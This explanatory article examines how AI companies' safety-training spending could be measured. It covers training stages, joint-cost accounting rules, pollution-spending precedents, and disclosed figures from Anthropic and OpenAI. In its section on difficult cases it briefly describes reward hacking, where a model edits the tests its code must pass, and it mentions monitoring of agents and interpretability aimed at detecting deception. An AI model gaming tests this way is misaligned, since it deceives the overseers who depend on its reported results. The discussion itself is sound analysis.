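# How Much AI Companies Invest in Safety Training, and What It Buys

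## What is safety training, and what goes into it?

Safety training aims to make a particular AI model refuse harmful requests, follow its intended rules and avoid deceptive or destructive behaviour. Most of it today concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models generate text piece by piece and increasingly work as agents that write code, search the web and operate other software. The companies that build them say they invest in making them safe, but few give a figure. A figure would mean little without knowing what the work involves, because much of it happens in the same process that makes the models useful.

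### From raw text to a released model

A language model begins with pretraining. The developer runs a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. A pretrained model has learned a lot from this text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3, asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, produced three more writing assignments instead.

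Safety work can begin in pretraining, with the choice of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The researchers used a large model to generate synthetic data, trained a classifier, and ran the classifier over the corpus. Together, these steps added less than 1% to the compute (computing power) used in the training run.

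Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. These include refusal examples, which pair a harmful request, such as one for help with a weapon, with an answer that declines. Developers tend to add borderline but innocent requests with full answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything that sounds alarming.

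The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come indirectly from people. To make InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, trained a second network, called the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then trained the language model using the reward model's scores.

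In newer systems, an AI model often does the judging. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, used fixed rules to check answers to reasoning and agent tasks, and a grading model with a written rubric for each prompt to judge answers to general requests. Anthropic trains on a longer document, a constitution that sets out the values and priorities it wants Claude to have. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the company uses the text in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses, and the text includes hard constraints such as a ban on help with bioweapons. Anthropic wrote *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) for general-access models and notes in the preface that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A figure for "Anthropic's safety training" would therefore average over models that did not all receive the same training.

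Companies evaluate a model before release, partly through adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke the behaviour that training was supposed to remove. Their findings often go back into the training data. After release, a company can add further protections. A misuse classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them, and monitoring systems track what agents do. These protections require additional computing power. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure from August 2026, after an incident involving the model-hosting site Hugging Face, that put the overhead of monitoring at about 20% of the compute used for the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to training it).

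### Four kinds of safety effort

Company statements often run these activities together under one word. It helps to keep four of them apart:

- Safety training changes a particular model: refusal examples, ranking by a constitution, feedback that marks down deception. Filtering the pretraining data belongs here too, since it alters what the model learns.
- Safety research produces methods or knowledge, whether or not any released model uses them.
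- Safety evaluation measures how a model behaves and leaves the weights alone.
- Safeguards are protections around a deployed model, such as classifiers and monitoring.

These kinds of safety work overlap. The work in the InstructGPT paper was both research and training, and a red-team session run as an evaluation can produce refusal examples that are then used in training. But their costs grow differently. A company trains a given model once or a few times, and the cost does not depend on how many people later use it. A misuse classifier runs on every request it screens, so a company with ten times the traffic pays roughly ten times as much for the same protection. Adding the two costs together would make a product seem more carefully safeguarded just because more people use it.

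In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose an accounting system that could reflect such differences. Companies would log every workload with its chip-hours, its type and the model involved. The paper's illustrative log includes entries for monitoring, a misuse classifier, research and customer traffic. Safety training would be harder to find in such a log, for reasons discussed below.

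### Compute, labour, data and money

All four kinds of effort use the same inputs. Compute can be measured in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars. Labour includes researchers, engineers and the contractors who write and rank answers. Data includes example answers, rankings, red-team transcripts and the simulated tasks that agents practise on. Money pays for the other three, so it seems like the natural common unit.

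Money has a flaw as a yardstick, though, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, brings out when it converts computation into cost:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak chip speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a workload achieves. Epoch assumes 15 to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating answers. At the midpoints of those ranges, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys half as much computation as a dollar spent on pretraining. Chip prices also vary, so two companies with identical budgets can do quite different amounts of training.

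The other inputs can substitute for one another, which makes rankings even less reliable. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, attributes 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement learning cost to an automated grader. Both do much the same job, but the contractors count as labour and the grader as compute. A company that replaced its human raters with a grading model would fall in a ranking by headcount and rise in a ranking by chip-hours, with no change in what its models learned to refuse.

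Counts of staff and compute can both leave out purchased data. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese-language account of a talk with SemiAnalysis analysts, the large labs' data budgets will pass $10 billion this year, and a single high-quality software-engineering task for reinforcement learning can sell for more than $10,000. When a lab buys such tasks from a vendor, the people who wrote them aren't on its payroll, and their work doesn't appear in its compute logs. Companies that publish figures have so far tended to cover only one input. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for instance, covers the allocation of compute.

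### How big the feedback stage was, and how it has grown

InstructGPT is the standard early example of the scale of safety training, though it is now dated. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), and the reinforcement learning run took 60. GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640, so the two later stages together came to about 1.8% of pretraining. The sets of prompts were also small, with about 13,000 for the example answers people wrote, 33,000 for the answers they ranked and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning run.

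*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that these figures leave out the cost of human labels, so they don't cover the full cost of post-training. The caution is fair, but including the labels would probably not change the order of magnitude. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

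Post-training has since grown substantially at the largest companies. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning took 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 and will take 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, and the companies did not supply the figures. Still, the direction fits what developers report. DeepSeek-AI gave post-training a budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost, and attributed other open models' weakness on hard tasks partly to too little spending at this stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also gives some experimental reason to expect the trend. It fitted the best split of a fixed compute budget at small scale and found that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the total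 grows.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *EngGPT2* (2026), a European model that cost about €500,000 to train, used about 4,000 of its roughly 250,000 chip-hours for post-training. That is 1.6%, close to the InstructGPT proportion. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each has a different denominator. EngGPT2's is the whole training pipeline, DeepSeek's is pretraining alone, and the SemiAnalysis estimate's is all the computing the two companies do, including serving customers.

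None of this shows that safety training has grown. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models, and the report shows a resulting rise from 58.4 to 72.6 on a software-engineering benchmark. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, describes post-training as having gone in 18 months from a fairly lightweight process to the main driver of progress in frontier models, but he means progress in what models can do. His slides also suggest that the safety portion could be small. In a day of production training at Microsoft AI, the median software-engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns, against two minutes and one turn for instruction-following. Refusals are usually short and take one turn, so a company could train on a very large number of them while adding little to its total compute. But teaching an agent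 to behave well through an hour of work would presumably take about as much compute as the coding tasks.

### From input to harm avoided

Even if a company published a clear figure for safety training, it would measure only inputs. Inputs make activities possible, activities change how a model behaves, and changed behaviour may prevent some harm in the world. People quote figures for these four things as if they were interchangeable.

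Not all of the resources a company puts into training become usable training. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI did not scale up post-training faster because doing so takes a lot of testing and experimentation, as well as high-quality data that is slow to design and collect. Two teams with the same budget can therefore end up with different amounts of usable training.

From activity to behaviour the InstructGPT results are instructive, because they are so uneven. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, which makes sense for a model trained to follow instructions. And the least toxic model in the human ratings was the one that had received only supervised fine-tuning,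 at 4.9 petaflop/s-days. The further 60 bought answers that people preferred, and on this measure no reduction in toxicity at all. (The authors suspected that the fine-tuned model scored well partly because its answers were short or degenerate.)

The last step, from behaviour to harm, is the hardest to observe. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* include polls, run with the firm Ipsos in June and September 2026, that found no detectable increase in the share of US adults experiencing cyber incidents since Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5. These polls measure harm, but their result can't be used to work out the value of a safety budget. It might reflect good refusal training, but it might equally reflect misuse classifiers, faster patching, criminals' slow adoption of the model, or a poll too coarse to detect a modest change.

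### One training run, two purposes

Safety gains are hard to separate from general improvements throughout this subject, including in preference training, the ranking method behind InstructGPT. Contractors ranked whole answers, and an answer could win because it was more useful, less offensive, or both. Training on these rankings pushed the model towards both at once. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That reduction could count as a gain in safety or only in general quality.

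Researchers have classified the same training as both alignment and capability work. Ouyang and colleagues presented the 60 petaflop/s-days as compute used to increase alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what people intend. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) treated the same training as a capability improvement. Because a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on three comparisons, the paper credited the method with a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the training compute. Some of the 60 petaflop/s-days also went toward preserving capability. Feedback training had made the model worse at certain standard language tests, a loss known as an alignment tax, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the run.

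Companies now combine safety training and capability training more closely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning at Anthropic as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. DeepSeek-AI merged its reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into a single stage because models trained on one thing after another tend to forget what they learned earlier. A company could run safety training separately to make its spending easier to track, but it might get a worse model. Because the same chips, engineers and often individual training examples serve both purposes, the share of a training run that counts as safety depends on the rule used to divide it.

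## How can safety spending be separated from capability spending?

Accountants call an expense that serves two products a joint cost. A farmer who keeps sheep for wool and meat knows what she paid for hay, but she can't tell from the bill how much of it went into the wool. She has to pick a rule, such as dividing the bill in proportion to what each product sells for. An AI company faces the same choice over a training run that makes its model both more useful and better behaved. Its safety share is its safety effort divided by some stated total (here, the compute used for R&D), so two companies with identical accounts could publish very different shares by picking different rules.

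### Sorting research by its purpose

Government statisticians have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s. In June 1963 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on guidelines for counting research and development (R&D). The *Frascati Manual 2015*, the current edition of those guidelines, defines R&D as "creative and systematic work" undertaken to increase the stock of knowledge and devise new applications of it. To qualify, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that others could reproduce.

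A lot of safety work would not count as R&D under the OECD's criteria. In one of the OECD's examples, routine blood tests for a check-up are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. By the same reasoning, running a standard set of safety tests on each new model would not count as R&D, but inventing a better test would. Applying a familiar refusal-training recipe to a company's latest model is closer to production than to research. Copying doesn't count either, because a business's findings have to be new to the firm and not already in use in the industry. A company that adopted a rival's published safety method might make its models much safer without adding to its R&D figure.

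AI companies use the term "R&D" more loosely than the Frascati Manual does. Their "R&D compute" generally includes experiments, data generation and training, but not serving customers. A company's R&D total could therefore differ from one based on the Frascati definition, even before anyone tries to separate safety from capability.

The manual divides R&D into three types by purpose. Basic research has no particular application in view, applied research has a specific practical aim, and experimental development is meant to produce new or improved products and processes. Safety and capability work can each be any of these. Much of safety research is probably closest to what the manual calls "oriented basic research". The OECD's example is work on energy-saving technologies that has a direction but no specific use yet.

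The OECD describes an R&D project as a set of activities organised and managed for a specific purpose, with its own objectives and expected outcomes. For government R&D budgets, its manual also lists socio-economic objectives, such as health, energy and defence, and a project with several goes under its main one. This rule is workable for a national budget, where errors across thousands of projects may partly cancel out, but it works badly for an AI company with a few enormous projects. If managers judged a 15-unit training run to be 60% about usefulness and 40% about honesty, none of the 15 units would count as safety spending, but all of them would if a small change in that judgement made honesty the main objective.

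One remedy is to divide the project into smaller pieces, and the OECD accepts that statisticians may have to do this with some projects when they sort them by type. This helps when a project has parts that can be separated. A company can separate a bioweapons test from the rest of an evaluation programme, since different people run it on different chips. But it can't split a contractor's single judgement that one answer is both more helpful and less offensive than another.

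Work intended to improve alignment can also increase capability, as InstructGPT's feedback training did. A statistician classifying that training by purpose would be right to call it alignment work, but a regulator trying to slow AI progress would care much more about the capability gain.

The 2002 edition of the manual listed health, information technology and biotechnology as areas of R&D that its classifications could not isolate directly. According to the OECD's *Science, technology and innovation policy*, statisticians often had to combine data from several classifications or write new survey questions to cover them. Anyone who wanted national figures on AI safety research would probably have to do the same.

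### Four rules for a joint cost

Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute in a year. Five serve safety alone, such as tests of whether a model would help someone make a bioweapon. Fifteen serve both safety and capability, and the remaining 80 serve capability alone. Call these amounts *S*, *J* and *C*. Every rule for dividing the joint work amounts to choosing a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

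$$\text{safety share} = \frac{S + wJ}{S + J + C}$$

| Rule | What counts as safety | *w* | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Only work with no capability benefit | 0 | 5% |
| Inclusive | All work with a safety benefit | 1 | 20% |
| Even split | Safety-only work and half the joint work | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Avoidable cost | Only what the company would save by dropping the safety aim | 0.2 | 8% |

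The strict rule, which counts work as safety spending only if it doesn't improve capability, makes safety spending hardest to inflate. Dean and Larsen, whose compute-logging scheme depends on such a line, come close to this rule by treating compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also helps safety. But researchers would generally prefer a technique that makes a model safer without an alignment tax, and ideally one that also makes it more useful. The strict rule excludes spending on a technique that improves both, yet fully counts spending on one that makes the model equally safe but less useful. The rule also has to specify how remote a capability benefit can be, since almost any knowledge about neural networks might help someone build a better one. Dean and Larsen allow for this in practice by accepting R&D with "minimal" capability effects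 as non-capability work.

The inclusive rule, by contrast, can overstate safety work. It fairly measures how much of a company's work contributes to safety at all. But if the company found a plausible safety benefit in 20 of its 80 capability units, its safety share would double from 20% to 40% without any change to its experiments. Applying the rule to both safety and capability also counts the joint work twice. With the original labels, safety would come to 20 units and capability to 95, for a total of 115 out of 100.

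With a fixed split, the safety and capability shares at least add up to the total, but nothing about the joint work makes half the right proportion. Counting a third of it as safety gives a safety share of 10%, and counting two thirds gives 15%. Research could in principle supply the right proportion. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses a rough version in a forecast of what would happen if regulators made companies spend 25% of their compute on safety research. The group, which forecasts AI development, assumed that this research would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on capability, so each unit of safety compute would advance capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. The group did not measure this figure.

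The avoidable-cost rule is closest to what an economist would mean by the cost of safety. If the company stopped caring about safety but still wanted the most useful model it could get, it would drop the five safety-only units. It would still need most of the joint training run, but perhaps without the refusal examples and the extra ranking, which would reduce the run from 15 units to 12. The avoidable cost is therefore 5 + 3 = 8 units.

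The three units are an estimate, because nobody observes that other company. Engineers could get some evidence by running both versions of the training at small scale. It is harder to decide what "dropping the safety aim" would involve. Customers don't want a chatbot that insults them, so a company with no interest in safety for its own sake would still train that behaviour away. Because that training is commercially necessary, it adds nothing to the avoidable cost. A company could therefore have very well-behaved models and a low avoidable cost, because it would have done most of the work anyway to satisfy customers.

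Avoidable costs do not have to add up to the total, either. Suppose that dropping the capability aim would save 10 of the 15 joint units, and dropping the safety aim would save 3. The company would need the other 2 units whichever aim it kept. An accountant who wants the two shares to sum to 100% has to assign those 2 units by some other rule.

The choice matters more when more of the work is joint. The gap between the strict and inclusive figures is always *J* divided by the total, or 15 percentage points in the example. If half of the company's R&D were joint and 5% served safety alone, the same accounts would support any figure from 5% to 55%. Companies have been moving toward more joint work, as with DeepSeek-AI's merged training stage. A published share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to count joint work. One example is the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic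 estimated for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### Defining capability work first

Another approach is to define capability work first and treat safety as part of what is left. Westover and Sheffield (2026) do this in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They want laws or voluntary commitments to restrict the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, and any such limit needs a standard definition of what it covers.

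They set three requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities." First, restricting compute for the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the definition. Third, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagreed about how much it advances AI.

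Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three. They make exceptions because a blanket limit would have drawbacks. Their classification is best understood as the blanket definition minus some kinds of work.

**External access** is the use of a company's models by people outside the company. Westover and Sheffield value it because it spreads both power and information about what the models can do. It also accounts for a lot of compute that does not directly train anything. Some customer traffic, though, may return as training data. Dean and Larsen put such traffic in its own category, at 2% of all compute in their made-up example. The AI Futures Project describes a bolder tactic, in which an outside firm uses a company's model to generate and grade training data and then sends the results back. To prevent this, the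 project suggests that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

Companies under a limit would have spare compute, and Westover and Sheffield want them to be able to use it for narrow safety activities that make AI safer. The exception has to be narrow because one that covered anything with a safety benefit would amount to the inclusive rule and exempt most of post-training.

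**Narrow product development.** Companies also do engineering that turns an existing model into something people can use. A better chatbot interface, for example, doesn't make the underlying model more capable. This exception also has to be narrow, because companies improve products partly by improving the models inside them.

**Capabilities activities** are all activities that fall outside the exceptions, and they count towards the limit. If the boundaries prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider removing the exceptions for safety, product development or both. Without the safety exception, all safety research would count as capability work. That would be reasonable for a regulator who mainly wants the limit to hold, though odd for anyone measuring safety effort.

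Two principles settle doubtful cases. First, activities that use little compute hardly matter, so nobody needs to argue over them. Second, wrongly counting harmless work as capability is much better than wrongly letting capability work through. The requirement that the definition withstand pressure helps explain this preference. A company loses only a little of its allowance if a regulator counts a harmless safety experiment as capability work. But if the regulator lets a type of capability research pass as safety, companies have a reason to move more of their research into that category, so a small error can grow.

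The preference makes sense for a cap, but it biases any safety figure derived from the same definition. In the example above, the result would usually land near the strict rule's 5%, with much of the useful joint work counted as capability. Westover and Sheffield say they don't intend the definition as an exact measure of what improves capability, so it would be a mistake to treat what remains as an exact measure of safety.

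The AI Futures Project is more pessimistic about whether safety and capability spending can be separated at all. It expects that most research "will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities", and that companies will know much more about the mixture than regulators do. It would prefer to check whether a company has published its code and results, which is easier to observe. A company that spent its compute for published safety research on capability research instead would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute and raise it later. At that level, it would not mind much if all the compute went to capability research.

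This would replace an argument about purpose with a fact that an auditor can check, but it could also make the research worse. Companies would be reluctant to use their best production code in experiments they had to publish, and safety research on older or simplified systems may be less informative about the newest ones. As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors confirm the work is safety research and estimate how much a company would gain by building any capability insights into its leading models. This would come much closer to measuring the research's effects, but it would be much harder to do.

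### Four difficult cases

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, such as which internal patterns correspond to a concept or precede a false answer. Many researchers do it for safety, hoping to detect deception that a model's answers would not reveal. But understanding a network better may also reveal why it fails at arithmetic. Taken literally, the strict rule would count none of the project as safety spending because of that possibility. The avoidable-cost rule could count all of it, provided that the company would cancel the project if it lost interest in safety. These two rules seemed the most conservative in the worked example, but they can give opposite answers here because the strict rule depends on the project's effects and the avoidable-cost rule depends on what the company would otherwise have done. For Westover and Sheffield's purposes, the classification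 of a small interpretability project hardly matters. A large one would have to qualify as narrow safety work, which is easier to argue if the findings stay out of capability training.

Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that its code is supposed to pass. Fixing this makes the model more honest and also better at programming, since customers want code that works. Inclusive accounting would count the whole fix as safety, and strict accounting would count none of it. The avoidable cost is probably close to zero too, because a company that cared only about sales would want the same fix. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives favors classifying the fix as capability, and Dean and Larsen include experiments to improve algorithms and data among their central examples of capability compute.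 This classification seems right for a limit on AI progress, but it would leave some of the most practically useful work on honesty out of safety figures.

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning run, which trained the model to follow instructions, used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute. If the run served both safety and capability, it contributed 0, 30 or 60 petaflop/s-days to safety under the strict, even-split and inclusive rules, respectively. The avoidable part, which would not have been spent without a safety goal, is unknown but was presumably small, because customers much preferred a model that did what they asked. The inclusive rule would also count as safety the training that made the model more toxic on request. Most definitions of capability work would include the run, so a company that wanted credit for safety would do better to isolate the examples in which the model learns to decline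 requests.

When AI agents do safety research, a company has to decide how far back to trace a cost. It can log the compute an agent uses during a week of work on a safety experiment against that experiment. Dean and Larsen divide such internal use into safety and capability according to whether it has significant capability effects, and would also record whether its output feeds into training. If the company trains its next model on the agent's successful attempts, the safety research has also produced training data for general research skill.

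The rules also differ on the cost of building the agent. An inclusive rule, if read literally enough, would let a company count the whole cost of training its best model as safety spending because safety researchers use it. The avoidable-cost rule handles this better. It counts only the cost of running the model, since a company that dropped safety research would train the model anyway. The AI Futures Project faces a similar difficulty in a proposal to restrict which models companies may use for AI research. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

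### The precedent of pollution spending

American manufacturers faced a similar accounting problem half a century ago. The US Census Bureau ran the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, and again for 1999. In *PACE Survey*, Ross, Gallaher and colleagues (2004) called it the only comprehensive source on the actual costs of pollution abatement in the United States. A separate government analysis produced the kind of share that people now want for AI safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997), the country spent $122 billion on pollution control in 1994, or about 1.76% of GDP. Business spent $65 billion of that.

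The survey divided manufacturers' capital spending into two types. End-of-line equipment, such as a chimney filter, treats pollution after a factory has produced it, while changes to the production process reduce how much pollution the factory produces. A filter is billed separately, and a steel plant could run without it. A cleaner-burning furnace may also use less fuel, and the plant's owner might have bought a new one anyway. Counting only the environmental part of that spending requires an estimate of what the plant would have paid for a furnace without the cleaner design, which is an application of the avoidable-cost rule. Spending on a misuse classifier can be separated like spending on the filter, but training a model on a constitution presents the same problem as the furnace.

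Process changes, which are harder to separate from other spending, grew from 17.4% of manufacturers' capital spending on air pollution abatement in 1973 to 48.3% in 1994. Because these changes made abatement part of how factories worked, nearly half of the reported figure in 1994 depended on someone's judgement of what a factory would have cost without it.

The 1983 form (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2018) also set rules for operating costs. Plants had to include labour, materials, depreciation, contractors' services, and extra fuel and power for all abatement equipment in operation that year, regardless of when they had installed it. They had to leave out interest, health and safety spending, and research and development, including work on better abatement methods. An AI survey that copied the form would therefore miss safety research entirely, although it would capture spending on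 safeguards fairly well.

Economists found several faults in the results. When the survey returned for 1999 after a five-year gap, its designers had changed many of the definitions. *A Change of PACE* (2004), a guide to using the new data, warned that even basic items such as operating costs could not be compared directly with those for 1994. Some items had kept their names while their definitions changed, so a reader of the published 1999 figures might not have noticed. A researcher who joined the two series could have mistaken the effect of new definitions for a real change in industry.

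Another concern was whether reported spending captured the full cost. Economists compared plants in three industries and estimated that each extra dollar of reported abatement cost went with a productivity loss of $3.11 in paper, $1.80 in oil and $5.98 in steel. If the reports had been complete, the loss should have been about a dollar, because the plant would have spent a dollar on inputs that added no output. The larger estimates suggest that plants left out costs such as managers' time and slower production. But plants with heavy abatement costs may also have been less productive for unrelated reasons, which comparisons of this kind can't fully rule out. Plants that relied mainly on process changes were more productive than those that relied on end-of-line equipment, although abatement operating costs seemed to reduce their productivity more.

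The EPA suspended the survey after the 1999 round to check how accurate the answers were. *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2007) describes this review and the redesign. As part of this work, an economist and an engineer visited four plants, in paper, steel, petroleum and electricity, to learn what cost records they kept. This was a sensible place to start, since a plant can't report a cost that its accounts don't distinguish. The new form went to about 20,000 plants and covered prevention, treatment, disposal and recycling, according to the Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures Survey* page.

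Some economists treated a factory as producing goods and pollution together, and used data from many plants to estimate how much output a plant gives up when it pollutes less. This meant they didn't have to decide how much of a furnace counted as pollution control. The equivalent for AI would be to compare how useful models are at different levels of safety, without dividing the training bill. But the method needs many comparable producers, and only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

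## What have AI companies disclosed about their safety spending?

AI companies each choose what to count as safety and what to divide it by, whereas American manufacturers answered the pollution survey on a common form. Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its R&D compute in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to safety research. In 2026, it estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. These percentages have different denominators, so readers can't use them to tell which company does more.

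### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its estimate on September 17, 2026, alongside measurements of how much of its research Claude performs and how well the company oversees the AI agents on its own systems. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

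The figure is the compute used for safety work divided by all the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D from July 13 to July 20, 2026. R&D compute excludes serving customers, so safety work's share of the company's total compute would be smaller. For example, if R&D used two thirds of all compute that week, safety work used 4% of the total.

What Anthropic's estimate covers depends on what the company counted as safety work, and accounts of the estimate use different terms. EconoTimes calls it safety work, while *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a Korean-language summary, calls it safety research. A figure for research alone would leave out the refusal examples and honesty training that go into a production run. If, for example, production training took 10% of R&D compute and a fifth of that served safety, including it would raise the share from 6% to 8%. Calculating that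 fifth would first require a rule for dividing compute that serves both safety and other purposes.

Anthropic sorted its workloads with a classifier. According to 박정환, outsiders who wanted to check the result would need Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the figures and let them rerun the classifier on a random sample of workloads. Without both, they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had counted, for example, a fix for reward hacking as safety or capability.

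One week may also not be typical, because large training runs and experiments start and stop. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week, and R&D as a whole normally uses 100. If a large training run finishes and 40 of those units move to serving customers, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety researchers are using the same amount of compute. A large safety experiment that happened to start on July 13 would also have raised the share, and one that ended on July 12 would not have been counted.

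Something similar happened at OpenAI a month later. After a security incident, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and moved safety and alignment workloads to its newly secured systems first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A safety share measured in those two weeks would probably have been unusually high, even if the amount of safety research had not changed.

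Anthropic cautioned that it expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. It also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't represent the company's overall effort, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. That is a fair point about interpretability work on small models, or about a researcher who spends a month designing a test that runs in an hour. But the argument also favors a company with a low share, and it doesn't apply to all safety research. Testing whether a safety method still works on the largest models, for example, takes a lot of compute.

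Anthropic also published a figure of 12% for AI-led R&D, in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The press has reported this figure in two incompatible ways. 박정환 reported that 12% of the compute used for AI-led R&D went to safety, twice the overall share. EconoTimes reported that AI-led R&D made up 12% of all R&D compute, which would not be a measure of safety spending. 박정환's summary may be more reliable, since it is more detailed and appeared the day after the announcement.

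If safety received 12% of the compute for AI-led R&D but 6% of R&D compute overall, safety work at Anthropic relies on AI researchers more than capability work does. For example, if AI-led work took a quarter of R&D compute, safety would have had only 4% of the rest, since 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%. The overall safety share would then rise as Claude led more of the research, unless the mix of AI-led work also changed. IT之家 reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and about 26% in August, though these are shares of tasks, not compute.

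### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 people.

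The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the promised compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it got far less, through a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra chips, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings. The sources said managers routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total never came close to 20%.

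These people spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or equity. After he resigned, Leike supported part of their account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but one said it had been there from the start. Nobody in the article claimed the team had received its 20%, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

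In 2026 The New Yorker put the team's actual share of OpenAI's compute at 1–2%. The same figures appear in Kahn's Fortune article, but there they are part of one possible schedule for keeping the 20% promise, not a measurement of what the team received. One of his sources complained that the company had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or "1% or 2%" for three years with most of the compute coming in the fourth.

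The schedule matters a great deal at a company that grows this fast. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Suppose that OpenAI had "secured to date" 100 units of compute in July 2023, used 100 units in the first year of the pledge, and then tripled its use each year. Over four years it would use 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units.

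| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, spread over four years | 20 units | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount in every year | 80 units | 2% |
| 20% of each year's own compute | 800 units | 20% |

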